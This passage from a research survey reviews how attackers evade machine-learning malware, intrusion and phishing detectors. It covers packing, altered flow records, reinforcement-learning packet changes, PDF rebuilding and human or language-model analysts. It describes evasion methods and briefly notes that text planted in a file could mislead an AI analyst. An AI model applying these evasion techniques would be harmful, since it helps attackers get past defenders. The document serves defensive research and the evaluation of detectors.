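Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, found no significant correlation (0.015) between how often a malware family was packed and how accurately a static classifier detected it. They used 67,000 malicious programs from 670 families and, like Aghakhani and colleagues, did not unpack the packed ones.

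This is compatible with the earlier results, because the classifier's training data included the same families and probably many of the same packers. The correlation also covers only malware. A classifier that treated packing as a sign of malware would detect packed malware very well, but the correlation would not reflect its false alarms on legitimate software.

The measure of packing was also incomplete. Dambra and colleagues looked for signatures of known packers and found them in 22% of the malware, a figure they call a lower bound. In Aghakhani and colleagues' collection, signatures identified the packer for only 7,582 of the 33,681 packed malicious files, or 22.5%. Many families that Dambra and colleagues counted as rarely packed may therefore have used custom packers. Their result supports only the narrower conclusion that common packers don't much reduce detection of malware families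 the classifier has already seen.

Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, examined which features such classifiers rely on. They trained classifiers on six mixtures of packed and unpacked files, each with 8,792 programs, and used a tool called TRUSTEE to build a simpler decision tree that imitates each classifier. They located each tree's most important features in the files.

When only the malware was packed, the most important feature in four of five runs was the text "QQSV", which is what the bytes of four common instructions in ordinary compiled code spell when read as letters. The text appeared in 3,018 of the 4,396 unpacked benign programs but in fewer than 400 of the packed malicious ones. The classifier was therefore relying on a sign that a file wasn't packed.

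After Mohammed and Zhang added packed benign files to the training data, the classifier's most important feature was usually bytes from digital certificates. In one run, a certificate pattern appeared in about two-thirds of the packed benign files and 4% of the packed malware. Balancing the data had changed which shortcut the classifier used, but it still didn't rely on what the programs did. Unpacking would probably remove the certificate bytes too, because the signature belongs to the outer file.

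The study's main dataset was the one Aghakhani and colleagues had built, so the study doesn't independently confirm the 2020 results. None of the six mixtures contained unpacked malware. Mohammed and Zhang also tried the method on EMBER data, where two of three runs produced trees that used a single feature, a different one each time. One of these features was whether a program imported a particular graphics function. That feature could hardly explain the classifier's accuracy of over 95%, so those trees were probably poor imitations of the classifier.

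### Packing as a reason for suspicion

Packing conceals a program's code, but a packed file often looks unusual, so a vendor might flag every packed file it can't open. This could also flag benign software. In files that Aghakhani and colleagues obtained from a security company, at least 75% of the malware was packed, but so was up to about 50% of the benign software, depending on the period.

With those figures, learning that a file is packed multiplies the odds that it is malicious by only 75/50 = 1.5. If 100 of every 10,000 files are malicious, flagging every packed file would catch 75 of them and raise 4,950 false alarms, so only 1.5% of the alarms would be correct. An earlier study of 3 million downloads, which Aghakhani and colleagues cite, found known packers in 58% of malicious files and 54% of benign ones. At those rates, packing would multiply the odds by less than 1.1.

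Some commercial products appear to have treated packing as a sign of malware anyway. In February 2019, Aghakhani and colleagues submitted 6,000 benign and 6,000 malicious programs for each packer to VirusTotal and examined the verdicts of six engines described as using machine learning on static features. The engines flagged 67% to 92% of the benign programs packed with the nine common packers.

The antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged packed benign programs about as often as packed malicious ones. One engine flagged 81.48% of the benign programs packed with PELock and 81.68% of the malicious ones. For every engine and every common packer, the two rates were within two percentage points of each other, so the verdicts were almost useless for telling malicious packed programs from benign ones. This was true even of UPX, one of the simplest packers to reverse. Either the engines did not unpack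 these files or unpacking had little effect on their verdicts, at least in the versions that VirusTotal ran at the time.

These errors can spread to other classifiers. If researchers use VirusTotal verdicts as labels, packed benign programs enter their training data as malware, and a new classifier learns the same association. Labelling packed files benign by default wouldn't solve this, because malware authors could then avoid detection just by packing their programs.

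### Recognising packed files with ordinary entropy

A vendor that wants to unpack only packed files has to recognise them. Many tools check for high entropy, often above 7 bits per byte, but some packers encode data to keep its entropy lower. Li and colleagues cite a study in which more than 30% of the malware examined used such encodings. Lowering the threshold would cause more false alarms. Checking each section separately would too, and in Li and colleagues' tests it increased them by as much as 818%.

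Entropy doesn't depend on the order of the bytes, but Li and colleagues' detector, Pack-ALM, uses that order. It translates the whole file, including data, into assembly code, the readable form of processor instructions. Real code gives sensible sequences of instructions, ordinary data gives somewhat odd ones, and packed data gives even odder ones. A language model trained on assembly code learns to tell the three apart.

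In tests on more than 37,000 samples, Li and colleagues report that Pack-ALM found packed data more accurately than entropy checks, signature tools and other language models. The samples included low-entropy files and files made with packers that weren't in the training data. A vendor can use Pack-ALM to choose which files to unpack and to locate the packed data in them. It doesn't detect whether a program is malicious, and the unpacker may still fail on a file that Pack-ALM correctly identifies as packed.

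### Counting the failures

To test whether unpacking undoes an evasion, researchers would run the same classifier on the same altered files before and after unpacking. They would alter some programs before packing and others afterwards. For comparison, they would include the unaltered malware and packed benign software. A second classifier, trained on unpacked files, would show how much of any change occurred because the first had not been trained on such files. The results would have to include every file that the unpacker failed to open or only partly restored.

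Leaving out the files that fail to unpack could make unpacking look much more effective than it is. Suppose the unpacker opens 800 of 1,000 altered malicious programs and the classifier misses 5% of those, or 40. If it also misses 42% of the 200 that stay packed, roughly the rate for unfamiliar packers in Aghakhani and colleagues' experiment, it misses another 84. The miss rate across all 1,000 programs is then 12.4%, but a paper that counted only the opened files would report 5%.

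The vendor could avoid those 84 misses by flagging every packed file that the unpacker can't open. But if half of its benign files are packed and the unpacker fails on a fifth of those too, this rule would wrongly flag 10% of all benign files, 100 times the 0.1% limit that many uses require. Sending the unopened files to slower behavioural analysis instead would avoid the automatic false alarms, but malware that detected the emulator during unpacking may detect it again during that analysis.

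## Whether traffic and documents can be rewritten into a standard form

A network intrusion detector examines packets on their way to a computer and must predict how that computer will interpret them. It can be wrong, just as a cleaning tool can parse a program differently from Windows. A device on the network can prevent this by rewriting the packets before they reach the detector or the computer, so that only one interpretation is left. This works well for odd headers and conflicting data, but does little about the timing and volume of traffic, which many machine-learning detectors depend on. Rebuilding a document can remove the malicious part, but it can also remove parts that the reader needs.

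### One stream of packets, several possible messages

Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, examined how attackers exploit ambiguities in network traffic. Some arise because the detector handles only part of a protocol. For example, senders can split a packet into fragments, and none of four commercial detectors tested in 1998 reassembled fragments correctly. A better detector would solve that problem but would still lack information about the receiving computer. When two fragments overlap and contain different data, some operating systems keep the data that arrived first and others don't.

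The detector may also be unable to determine whether a packet will reach the receiver. Each packet has a "time to live", a number that every router on the way reduces by one, and a router discards the packet when the number reaches zero. A packet can therefore pass the detector but expire before it arrives.

Suppose a sender transmits two versions of a four-letter word, "root" and "nice", one letter per packet. If the detector can't tell which version of each letter the receiver will accept, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible words, including "rice" and "noot". The detector could analyse all 16, but twenty such letters would give more than a million possibilities. It could also raise an alarm whenever two versions conflict, but Handley and colleagues point out that harmless traffic contains such conflicts too. The alarm would also show only that an attack might be under way, not which one.

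### The traffic normalizer

The proposed solution is a traffic normalizer, a device that all incoming traffic passes through before it reaches the detector. It stores the first version of each letter and overwrites any later version that conflicts with it, so the detector and the receiver get the same word.

Handley and colleagues examined packet headers field by field for values that two computers might treat differently. They listed 73 changes that a normalizer could make, and their program, norm, makes 54 of them. It reassembles fragmented packets before forwarding them, and splits them again if the next link requires smaller ones. It discards packets with incorrect checksums, trims bytes beyond a packet's stated length and resets bits that the standard requires to be zero. It also raises low time-to-live values so that packets don't expire inside the network. Handley and colleagues recommend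 making every safe change, even if it prevents no known attack.

On a PC that cost less than $1,000, norm processed 101,000 packets per second from a recording of ordinary traffic, or about 397 megabits per second. Copying the same packets without checking them was about seven times as fast. The test moved packets within the computer's memory, so it left out the time needed to receive and send them. Handley and colleagues concluded that a version built into the operating system could probably handle a link carrying 100 megabits per second in each direction. Computers and many links are now much faster, so these figures are a poor guide to the processing time needed today.

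Memory is a bigger weakness, because the normalizer has to store fragments until a packet is complete and data until the receiver acknowledges it. When the researchers cut the recorded packets into tiny fragments and shuffled them over increasing distances, the rate fell from 86 to 41 megabits per second, and the number of incomplete packets in memory rose from 70 to 335. An attacker could also send fragments of packets that never become complete. Norm limits the memory for fragments and discards the oldest when it runs out. Under attack, it can also wait for a computer inside the network to reply before tracking a connection.

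An overloaded normalizer can block traffic it can't track, whereas a detector that only watches copies of packets lets traffic through unexamined when it is overloaded. Blocking is safer against evasion, but an attacker who fills the normalizer's memory may be able to cut off legitimate connections.

### Connections that a normalizer can harm

Some packets are ambiguous but perfectly legal, and rewriting them can interfere with the purpose for which somebody sent them.

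| Change | Question it settles | What it can harm |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a low time to live | Will the packet reach the receiver? | Traceroute, a tool that maps a route by sending packets meant to expire |
| Clear the "don't fragment" flag | Will a router discard the packet for being too large? | The method by which senders find the largest packet a route accepts |
| Remove optional IP header fields | How will routers and the receiver treat them? | Some diagnostic tools, and connections that specify their own route |
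| Remove the window-scaling option | How much data will the receiver accept at once? | The speed of fast long-distance connections |

Restarting the normalizer can harm open connections, because the restarted normalizer has no record of how they began. An earlier design ended these connections. Norm instead removes the data from an unfamiliar incoming packet and forwards the rest as a probe. If the connection is real, the computer inside the network acknowledges the probe, norm starts tracking the connection, and the sender retransmits the missing data. But the two computers agree on a window scaling value only when they connect, and Handley and colleagues knew of no reliable way to recover it later. A site therefore has to save the value somewhere that survives a restart, forbid window scaling on all connections, or accept some ambiguity.

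A few ambiguities can't be removed at this level. TCP, the protocol that carries most internet connections, lets a sender mark a character as urgent. If the sender marks the "b" in "robot", the receiving program may get either "robot" or "root", depending on its settings. The normalizer would need those settings to choose correctly.

### Changes to a flow record

Encryption hides the content of much network traffic, and inspecting every packet takes a lot of computing power. Many detectors therefore use flow records, which summarise an exchange between two computers with figures such as its duration and the number of bytes sent (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021, *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*).

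Suppose a client sends four packets containing 200, 200, 200 and 600 bytes of data at 0, 1, 3 and 6 seconds after the connection begins. The table compares this flow with three altered versions, ignoring header sizes.

| | Original | Last packet split into three fragments | Record edited directly | Padding and delays added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packets | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Bytes of data | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,600 |
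| Mean bytes per packet | 300 | 200 | 450 | 400 |
| Duration | 6 s | 6 s | 6 s | 12 s |
| Longest gap | 3 s | 3 s | 7 s | 6 s |
| Result | Accepted | Restored to the original | Rejected | Accepted as altered |

A normalizer reassembles the fragments, so a detector behind it computes the original record. The directly edited record is inconsistent, because four packets with a mean of 450 bytes must total 1,800 bytes, and a six-second flow can't include a seven-second gap. The padded and delayed version is consistent and follows the protocol. The normalizer trims bytes beyond a packet's stated length, but this padding is inside the data, and whether it matters depends on the receiving program.

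The normalizer also can't distinguish gaps caused by the attacker from those caused by a busy network or a person pausing to read. It could give all traffic the same timing and volume by sending packets of equal size at fixed intervals. This would erase the attacker's changes, but it would also slow legitimate connections and make a video call look like a file download. A defender who only wants to classify the traffic can get similar protection by leaving timing and volume out of the classifier.

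### Altered records that could not exist

Edited records are a problem for researchers more than for network operators. A working detector computes its records from packets, so an outside attacker can't submit a record with contradictory values. Editing the records would require access to the detector, and Apruzzese and colleagues note that a defence is already compromised if an attacker has that access. In an experiment, however, a researcher can easily change the numbers in a record and give the result straight to a classifier.

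Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 98 publications and found various studies that do this without asking whether the altered traffic could exist. They illustrate the problem with an attack called Slowloris, which ties up a web server by keeping many connections open. In their example, the gaps between packets range from 20 to 30 seconds, and the server closes any connection that has been idle for more than 30. They consider three altered records that might all evade a classifier:

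- With gaps of 22 to 28 seconds, the attack still works.
- With gaps of 18 to 32 seconds, the server closes the connection and the attack fails.
- With a minimum of 26 seconds and a maximum of 24, the traffic can't exist.

If an experimenter counted all three records as successes, two-thirds of the reported evasions would be useless to an attacker. The experimenter can exclude the impossible record with simple arithmetic, but excluding the harmless one requires knowing the server's time limit or running the attack against a test server.

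Even a consistent record may depend on unrealistic assumptions about the attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues ask experimenters to state whether the attacker can access the training data, knows the features, knows the model, receives the detector's verdicts, and changes the traffic itself or only the features. They applied these questions to published attacks and found few with realistic assumptions, though more recent work was improving.

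### Scoring features by how easily they change

A defender can estimate which features an attacker could change and keep the others. elShehaby and Matrawy (2024) propose a way to do this in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS*. They give each feature five values between 0 and 1 and combine them as

score = (*s*₁ × *s*₂ × *s*₃ × *s*₄ × *s*₅)^(1/5).

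A score of 0 means an attacker can't usefully change the feature, and a score of 1 means nothing prevents them from doing so.

| Value | Question | How it is set |
|---|---|---|
| *s*₁ | Does the connection depend on it? | 0 for addresses, ports, protocols and similar fields, otherwise 1 |
| *s*₂ | How many different values can it take? | 0.5 for two values, rising to 1 at 255 |
| *s*₃ | How many other features, *c*, are correlated with it? | 0.5 + 0.5/2ᶜ |
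| *s*₄ | Can the attacker reach it? | 0 if it describes the server's replies or other connections and isn't correlated with anything the client sends, 0.5 if it is correlated with several such features, otherwise 1 |
| *s*₅ | Does changing it require altering the whole flow? | 0.5 for means and similar statistics, otherwise 1 |

Suppose the longest gap between the client's packets is correlated with three other features. Then *s*₃ = 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.5625, the other values are 1, and the score is about 0.89. The mean gap has the same values except that *s*₅ is 0.5, which lowers the score to about 0.78. Scores of 0.87 or more count as high, so the longest gap is in the high class and the mean gap is in the medium class.

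This difference is hard to justify. In the flow above, delaying only the last packet by six seconds raises the mean gap from two seconds to four, so the attacker doesn't need to alter the whole flow. The zeros are even more doubtful when malware contacts a server that its author controls, because the author can then choose the server's address and port and the size and timing of its replies. The scores fit attacks on someone else's server much better.

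In the public UNSW-NB15 dataset, 25 of 47 features scored 0 and 18 were in the high class. A neural network trained only on the features that scored 0 was 98.79% accurate, compared with 98.83% for one trained on all 47. On an improved version of the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset, all the models were at least 99.9% accurate with either set of features.

These results suggest that the changeable features add little, but the datasets may simply be easy. The reduced models could still use information derived from destination addresses and ports, such as region and application. These details might help identify the staged attacks in a test network with few machines, but they might be much less useful elsewhere.

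elShehaby and Matrawy then tested an existing attack that adds a few random bytes to packets without any knowledge of the classifier. It evaded a support vector machine (a standard type of classifier) in 22.5% of attempts with TCP traffic and 39.4% with UDP, a simpler protocol. It also evaded one of two neural networks in 38.4% of attempts with UDP. The other neural network and a random forest resisted it completely. Once the models used only features that scored 0, it never succeeded.

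The zero is less impressive than it looks, because if an attack changes only features that the classifier doesn't use, the classifier's input and output stay the same. The test confirms that the score identified the features this attack changes, but it doesn't show what an attacker could do with the remaining features.

A vendor can also keep its existing classifier and replace the risky features with constant values, such as their medians in the training data. In elShehaby and Matrawy's tests on a third dataset, doing this without retraining reduced the share of malicious traffic that the support vector machine detected from 99.7% to 30.6%. When they retrained it with the constants, it again detected 99.7%. They also partly repaired the classifier without retraining it, by adjusting its decision threshold and other settings.

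### Traffic built from packets

An attack can avoid impossible records by altering packets and computing the record from the altered packets. *PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. The program adjusts the length, timing and flags of one packet at a time. It earns a reward when the classifier's verdict moves towards benign, and loses reward when the traffic's rate or packet lengths move too far from those of the original attack. The totals, means and gaps always agree because they come from the same packets.

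You et al. tested five types of attack against six classifiers, including two neural networks and a random forest. On average, 92.78% of the malicious flows that a classifier had detected evaded it after alteration, and the rate was at least 87.4% for every combination of attack type and classifier. Validity checks on flow records would therefore have done little to stop this attack.

The altered traffic sometimes differed greatly from the original. In password-guessing attacks against one of the neural networks, the traffic rate changed by an average of 76%. If all of that was a slowdown, guessing the same number of passwords would take about four times as long. In scans for open ports, the gaps between packets changed by an average of 82% against the random forest. In denial-of-service attacks that depend on a low traffic rate, added bytes tended to raise the rate.

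It is uncertain whether the altered attacks would still work. The system preserves the original content and follows rate and flag rules for each type of attack, but You and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation relies heavily on datasets, and they leave work with real malicious traffic for later. Training also used the classifier's probabilities over thousands of rounds. An outside attacker would rarely get such feedback from a working detector, but might get it from a copy.

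They also had no normalizer in front of the classifiers. A normalizer that removed unnecessary header options would undo some of the added header length and block or correct certain illegal combinations of flags. The padding in the data and the changed gaps would remain. Retraining the classifiers without the features that elShehaby and Matrawy score highly would be a more demanding test, because most of the features this attack changes are among them.

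### Rebuilding a PDF

A PDF file consists of numbered objects, such as pages, fonts and images, and an index that gives their positions. It can also contain scripts, fillable forms, attachments and objects that no page uses. Software that edits a PDF may append new versions of some objects and leave the old ones in place, so one file can contain several versions of the same page.

A rebuilding tool reads the file, selects what it needs to display the pages and writes a new PDF with a new index. This removes unused objects, old versions and stray bytes. If an attacker changed only those parts, rebuilding removes the whole alteration. The tool keeps any text added to a visible page. It also keeps fonts that a page uses, and fonts misled the PDF classifier mentioned earlier.

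Vendors often sell such tools as "content disarm and reconstruction", usually for email attachments and downloads. The strictest kind turns every page into a picture and makes a new PDF from the pictures. This removes nearly everything except the page's appearance. Unless the tool adds text recognised from the pictures, people can no longer search or copy the text, and screen readers can't read it aloud.

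Even milder tools remove things that some readers need. Without its scripts, an order form may no longer calculate the total. If the tool also converts the form fields to plain text, the recipient can't fill them in. A digital signature covers the exact bytes of the signed file, so any rebuilt version fails the check even if every page looks the same. The vendor can verify the signature beforehand and tell the recipient that it was valid, but the recipient may later need to prove this to a court or a business partner, so somebody has to keep the original.

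### Delivering the new file or only classifying it

With Windows programs, the defender cleans a copy for the classifier, since the cleaned malware would still work if a user ran it. In a malicious PDF, however, the harmful part is often a script or an attachment that the recipient doesn't need, and removing it can make the file safe to open. If the recipient gets only the file rebuilt without that part, it matters much less whether the classifier would recognise the original as malicious.

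Classifying the rebuilt file and then delivering the original would be a serious mistake. If the tool removed a malicious script, the classifier would correctly find the rebuilt file harmless, but the recipient would still get the script. A defender who plans to deliver the original should put its scripts and attachments into a standard form and classify them too. Deleting them makes sense only if the recipient never gets them.

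Traffic normalizers must deliver the packets they rewrite, but for a different reason. If a detector only changed its own copy of the traffic, choosing one version of each letter in the "root" and "nice" example, the receiver might still accept the other. Sending both the same packets removes the ambiguity.

Mistakes also do more harm when the rebuilt document is the one delivered, because the tool may have deleted a harmless form that somebody needs for their work. Suppose a company receives 10,000 PDFs a day and 4% of them need a working form, script or signature. Rebuilding every file would cause up to 400 requests for originals a day. If staff release those originals without further checks, an attacker can get around the rebuilding by sending a document that appears to need a signature. The company could instead open the originals in an isolated viewer, or release them only after a slower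 examination.

Rebuilding can't remove harm that is in the visible content. A false invoice with a criminal's bank details still works after rebuilding, because the reader is meant to see those details. An image that exploits a fault in the viewing software may also remain if the tool copies it unchanged. Decoding the image and saving it again will often break the exploit, but the tool then has to process the malicious image itself, so it should run isolated from the rest of the network.

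The company also needs a rule for files the tool can't read, such as password-protected confidential documents, just as it does for programs that can't be parsed or unpacked. Tests of the tool should count these files and the ordinary documents that stop working after rebuilding. Otherwise a tool that blocks every file it can't read and removes every form could appear perfect.

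## Whether people notice altered artifacts

Whether an altered artifact is plausible depends on human judgment, so it must be tested on people, and different people see different things. Phishing victims see a web page, malware victims see what a program does on the screen, and programmers read source code. Malware analysts rarely have the source code, so they work from machine instructions, approximate reconstructions of the code and automatic reports. Researchers have tested phishing victims fairly thoroughly and programmers a little, but there seems to be no published study of how often malware analysts notice that a program has been altered to evade a classifier.

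### Phishing victims

Yuan and colleagues ran two studies with 235 people each. Every participant rated screenshots of seven genuine pages and eight phishing pages, and the researchers asked what had influenced each rating. In one study, the phishing pages were unaltered. In the other, four were pages the researchers had altered to evade their own detector, and four were real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial one. Participants knew the study was about phishing, so they were probably more alert than real victims.

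| Change to the phishing page | Recognised as phishing | Explanations that mentioned the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | – |
| Spelling mistakes | 85% | 69 of 93 |
| Images added at the bottom | 50% to 56% | 8 of 61 |
| Password shown as it is typed | 50% to 56% | 11 of 137 |
| New background image | 50% to 56% | 3 of 89 |
| Real evasive pages | 63% | unknown |

The two groups accepted genuine pages at about the same rate (86% and 88%), so one group wasn't simply more suspicious than the other. Only the spelling mistakes made the researchers' pages significantly easier to recognise as fake. The real evasive pages were also easier to recognise, but they came from different criminals and imitated only eight of the 15 brands, so they may just have been worse imitations.

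The last column shows that people can recognise a malicious page without noticing the alteration. Many participants who correctly rejected a page gave reasons unrelated to the alteration, such as a request to log in where the real company wouldn't require it.

Attackers can benefit from an alteration even if most people notice it. The researchers' detector caught 98% of ordinary phishing pages, so if criminals tried to send 1,000 people to such pages, 20 people would reach one and about 10 would be deceived. If adding spelling mistakes got every page past the detector, all 1,000 would see one and about 150 would be deceived. If a new background got every page through instead, between 440 and 500 would be deceived.

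In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) showed 126 participants 18 real phishing pages that a company's detector had been unsure about, along with two genuine pages, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each screenshot showed a web page of a popular brand. The phishing pages averaged about 4, and the first five averaged about 4.5. People with a strong interest in IT were no more sceptical than others at the start, but became more so later.

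These ratings probably overstate how convincing evasive pages are. The researchers deliberately included good imitations, but most of the hundreds of pages the company supplied were poor ones. The statement was also ambiguous, since someone might agree that a screenshot shows Facebook's login page without considering whether it is a copy. Everyone saw the pages in the same order, with the most convincing ones near the start, so the later drop in ratings could have come from growing suspicion or from worse pages. Yuan and colleagues also note that the study had no unaltered phishing pages for comparison. The study still shows that people who aren't expecting phishing will accept some pages that a commercial detector classed as doubtful.

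Familiarity with a brand did not protect people in either study. In the 2023 study, people who knew the brand were slightly easier to deceive. Yuan and colleagues found that people who often visited a brand's website judged its pages less accurately.

Malware victims see only what a program does. *I'm regretting that I hit run* (2025) describes a laboratory study in which 36 people installed real benign and malicious software on a Windows laptop. In a second session, they also had a tool that showed which files a program opened and which countries it contacted. An overlay would not change what the program does or what the tool shows, though it might make the download noticeably larger.

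### Programmers reading source code

Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019), in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, tested whether programmers could recognise altered source code. They rewrote programs to mislead two classifiers that identify a program's author from coding style. The changes altered the style but not the program's results, for example by replacing one kind of loop with another. They reduced the classifiers' accuracy from over 88% to 1% and usually affected fewer than five lines in files that averaged 74.

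They then gave nine files to each of 15 people: four undergraduates, six graduate students and five professional computer scientists. All nine solved the same programming problem, but each had a different author. Three were unaltered examples. The participants had to label the other six "original" or "modified", knowing that three of the six were modified. They were right 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

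The study is too small to show whether participants did better than guessing. It produced only 90 judgements, and individual scores varied so much that the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between 48% and 72%. Several participants mistook unused definitions or inconsistent style for signs of alteration when the original author had written the code that way. The programs came from a coding contest, where people write quickly and have little reason to tidy up, so these oddities were already common and a poor sign of alteration.

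The result has limited relevance to malware. Quiring and colleagues left out junk code and unusual syntax because these would look implausible, but many attacks on malware classifiers add such code. An analyst would also see the compiled program, and compilation removes many differences of style. For example, two kinds of loop that look different in source code can become nearly the same machine instructions.

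*Junk code* (2024) comes closer to the analyst's task. In an online experiment, practitioners from industry and universities looked for junk code in evasive samples of varying complexity. Experience in software development affected how well they identified it, but experience in security had surprisingly little effect. Extra time didn't help much either, because participants found most of the junk early or not at all. Software experience may matter more because recognising useless code depends mainly on knowing what useful code looks like, which people learn by writing it. If so, a security team's malware specialists may not be its best judges of whether code belongs in a program.

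### What an analyst has to judge

Analysts often start from a sandbox report, which lists a program's static properties and what it did when run. *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification* studied this kind of work with a game in which 38 experts and 72 novices classified unknown programs from detailed reports. Both groups based their decisions on roughly the same features. The players weren't asked to look for signs of alteration, so the study doesn't show whether they would have noticed any.

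Plausibility appears to depend on what the analyst is given. Code that never runs leaves no trace in the behavioural part of an analysis report, however strange the code looks. An extra section may appear among the static properties. An analyst who also reads the code could find both.

An analyst can also fail to notice an alteration and still reach the right verdict, as many of Yuan and colleagues' participants did. Many attacks only add material, so the original malicious code is still in the file. An analyst might mistake the added code for an ordinary advertising library but still find the code that steals passwords and call the app malicious. Plausible additions help an attacker fool an analyst only if they make the malicious part harder to find, or if the analyst stops looking early because the rest of the program seems normal.

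### Code taken from real apps

Researchers who don't test their artifacts on people often argue that the artifacts are plausible by construction. Pierazzi and colleagues, for example, took working pieces of code from real benign apps, along with the code that prepares their inputs. It is reasonable to expect such code to look ordinary, because a developer wrote it for a purpose, its parts fit together, and its results are used. In some earlier attacks, by contrast, the inserted calls were unconnected to the rest of the program.

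Pierazzi and colleagues also limited the permissions each addition could bring, and compared the altered apps with benign ones on several statistics. The vast majority of the altered apps fell within a range that covers 99.7% of benign apps. That range is so wide that an app with a value higher than 99% of benign apps would still be inside it. They call the comparison qualitative, and it can't show how the code looks to a reader.

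A real component can still be out of place in its new host. Suppose 5% of all apps have a screen for booking hotels, but only one torch app in 10,000 does. The screen looks normal to anyone who compares it with apps in general, but an analyst who knows that the app is supposed to be a torch may wonder why it is there.

Moving code can also leave traces that weren't in either app. Scano and colleagues give an example from Pierazzi and colleagues' method. To add a single web address, the software brought in a whole class (a unit of code) from an advertising library. It also added a placeholder for one of Android's own telephone classes, with a method that only raises an error with the text "Stub!". Android supplies the real class, so an analyst has some reason to ask why the app contains a dummy version.

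Developers of ordinary apps, however, include large libraries and use only a small part of them, so analysts presumably often see code unrelated to an app's purpose. They may therefore ignore a hotel screen in a torch app and take the dummy class for a developer's mistake. We can't determine whether analysts would notice such changes from how the code was made. Scano and colleagues complained that nobody had tested this on analysts, and that still appears to be true.

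In other cases, the only evidence offered for plausibility is that the artifact works. When Pierazzi and colleagues compared attacks from several fields, they listed under plausibility that altered PDFs still open, that added function calls raise no errors, and that their own altered apps install and start. However, an app that installs and starts can still look absurd to anyone who reads its code.

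### Language models as analysts

Since 2025, researchers have also tested large language models on parts of the analyst's job. *TraceRAG* (2025) uses one to write reports on Android apps, and had specialists from Google's Android security team review reports on apps already flagged as malware. In 22 of 30 responses, the specialists said the report had not missed any major type of behaviour. In two they said it had, and in six they were unsure. This is encouraging for a first draft that a specialist will check, but because all the apps were already under suspicion, it is little evidence of whether the system would recognise a harmless one.

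The benchmark in *Is "Knowing It's Malicious" Enough?* (2025) compares models' findings with human experts' reports on 230 malicious apps and 25 benign ones. The benign apps represent a detector's false alarms. With so few of them, even a model that classified all 25 correctly might wrongly flag up to about 11% of benign apps in general.

The stated reason for making 10% of the benchmark's apps benign is that this share is consistent with detectors' false positive rates. But a false positive rate is a share of all benign apps, not of flagged ones. If 100 of 10,000 apps are malicious, a detector that catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 10% of the benign apps raises 990 false alarms, so about 91% of the apps sent to the model would be benign. A model that tends to agree with the detector could do well on the benchmark and be nearly useless for reviewing flagged apps.

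Neither set of figures shows whether irrelevant code distracts a model, or whether text planted in a file can mislead it. A defender can measure both by giving the model the original and altered versions of the same app and comparing the reports. Models can give different answers to the same input, so the defender should run each version several times to avoid mistaking ordinary variation for an effect of the alteration.

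### An experiment with malware analysts

A study of human analysts would need four kinds of file: malware and benign software, each in original and altered versions. Without the altered benign files, every altered file would be malicious, and analysts could score well by treating anything odd as proof of malice. Some original files should also go through the same editing software with nothing added, in case analysts learn to recognise its output.

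Each analyst would see only one version of any program, use their normal tools, and not know that the study was about alterations. They would give a verdict on each file and list anything unusual. This neutral request avoids the warning that Yuan and colleagues gave their participants, but still shows whether analysts noticed the alteration. Some analysts would have 15 minutes per file, as they might when sorting a long queue, and others would have several hours. The junk-code experiment suggests that extra time might make little difference, but it used code samples, which are much smaller than whole programs.

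The study would have to be far larger than the one with 15 programmers. If analysts correctly identify 80% of the original malware and 70% of the altered malware, researchers need about 290 judgements of each version, or 580 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 38 experts, as in the malware game, each would have to examine 15 or 16 malicious programs and perhaps as many benign ones. At 15 minutes per file, that would take each expert about eight hours. At several hours per file, it would take weeks, so researchers could probably use the longer limit for only a small part of the collection.

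## What complete detection systems do with altered files

An altered file usually has to pass several automatic checks before it reaches an analyst. In experiments on whole systems, these checks stopped most of the files that had evaded a single classifier, but they were much less effective against attackers who knew what the checks tested for.

### One alarm among several stages

Suppose a system runs three checks in turn and blocks a file at the first alarm. Malware gets through only if all three miss it. If each check misses 20% of altered malware, 0.8% gets through when the misses are independent, but 20% gets through when all three miss the same files.

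A system that flags a file when any of its three checks does will also flag more benign files than a single check would. If each check wrongly flags 1% of benign files and the errors don't overlap, the system wrongly flags 3%. To bring the total back to 1%, the vendor has to make the checks require stronger evidence before flagging a file, and they then catch less malware. Each stage also fails to read some files, and the system must still give a verdict on those.

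Ponte, Trizna and colleagues (2024) measured these effects on SLIFER, a system they assembled from public parts. It first applies about 2,700 YARA rules, then MalConv, then an EMBER model. Files that raise no alarm go to an emulator, and a model called Nebula scores the record of what the files did. The table gives the results for 17,500 malicious and 10,000 benign programs, with unreadable files counted as benign.

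| Stage | Malware detected | False alarms | Files it could not analyse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 34% | 0.9% | 0% |
| MalConv | 74% | 4.8% | 0% |
| EMBER model | 75% | 0.3% | 0.04% |
| Emulator and Nebula | 41% | 0.8% | 45% |
| Whole system | 89% | 6.4% | 20% |

The false alarm rates of the four stages add up to 6.8%, so the false alarms hardly overlap. The whole system detects more malware than any one stage, but a single model can also detect more if it is allowed more false alarms. Ponte and colleagues tuned the thresholds and compared SLIFER with the EMBER model alone on held-out files. The EMBER model detected 95% of the malware with 7.1% false alarms, while SLIFER detected 92% with 6.1%. The extra stages therefore seem to have added little on unaltered malware.

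Most of the files that crashed the emulator were benign. Treating every unreadable file as malware would have raised SLIFER's false alarm rate from 6.4% to 26%, and from 4.1% to 38% on a second, older collection. Ponte and colleagues therefore recommend letting such files through, even though attackers could exploit this.

### Why added content set off some rules and switched off others

To test SLIFER against evasion, Ponte and colleagues took 1,000 malicious programs that the EMBER model detected and added benign content until the model no longer detected them. This worked for 388 programs when they added sections and for 469 when they appended bytes. They then ran those files through the full SLIFER system and through versions with one stage removed.

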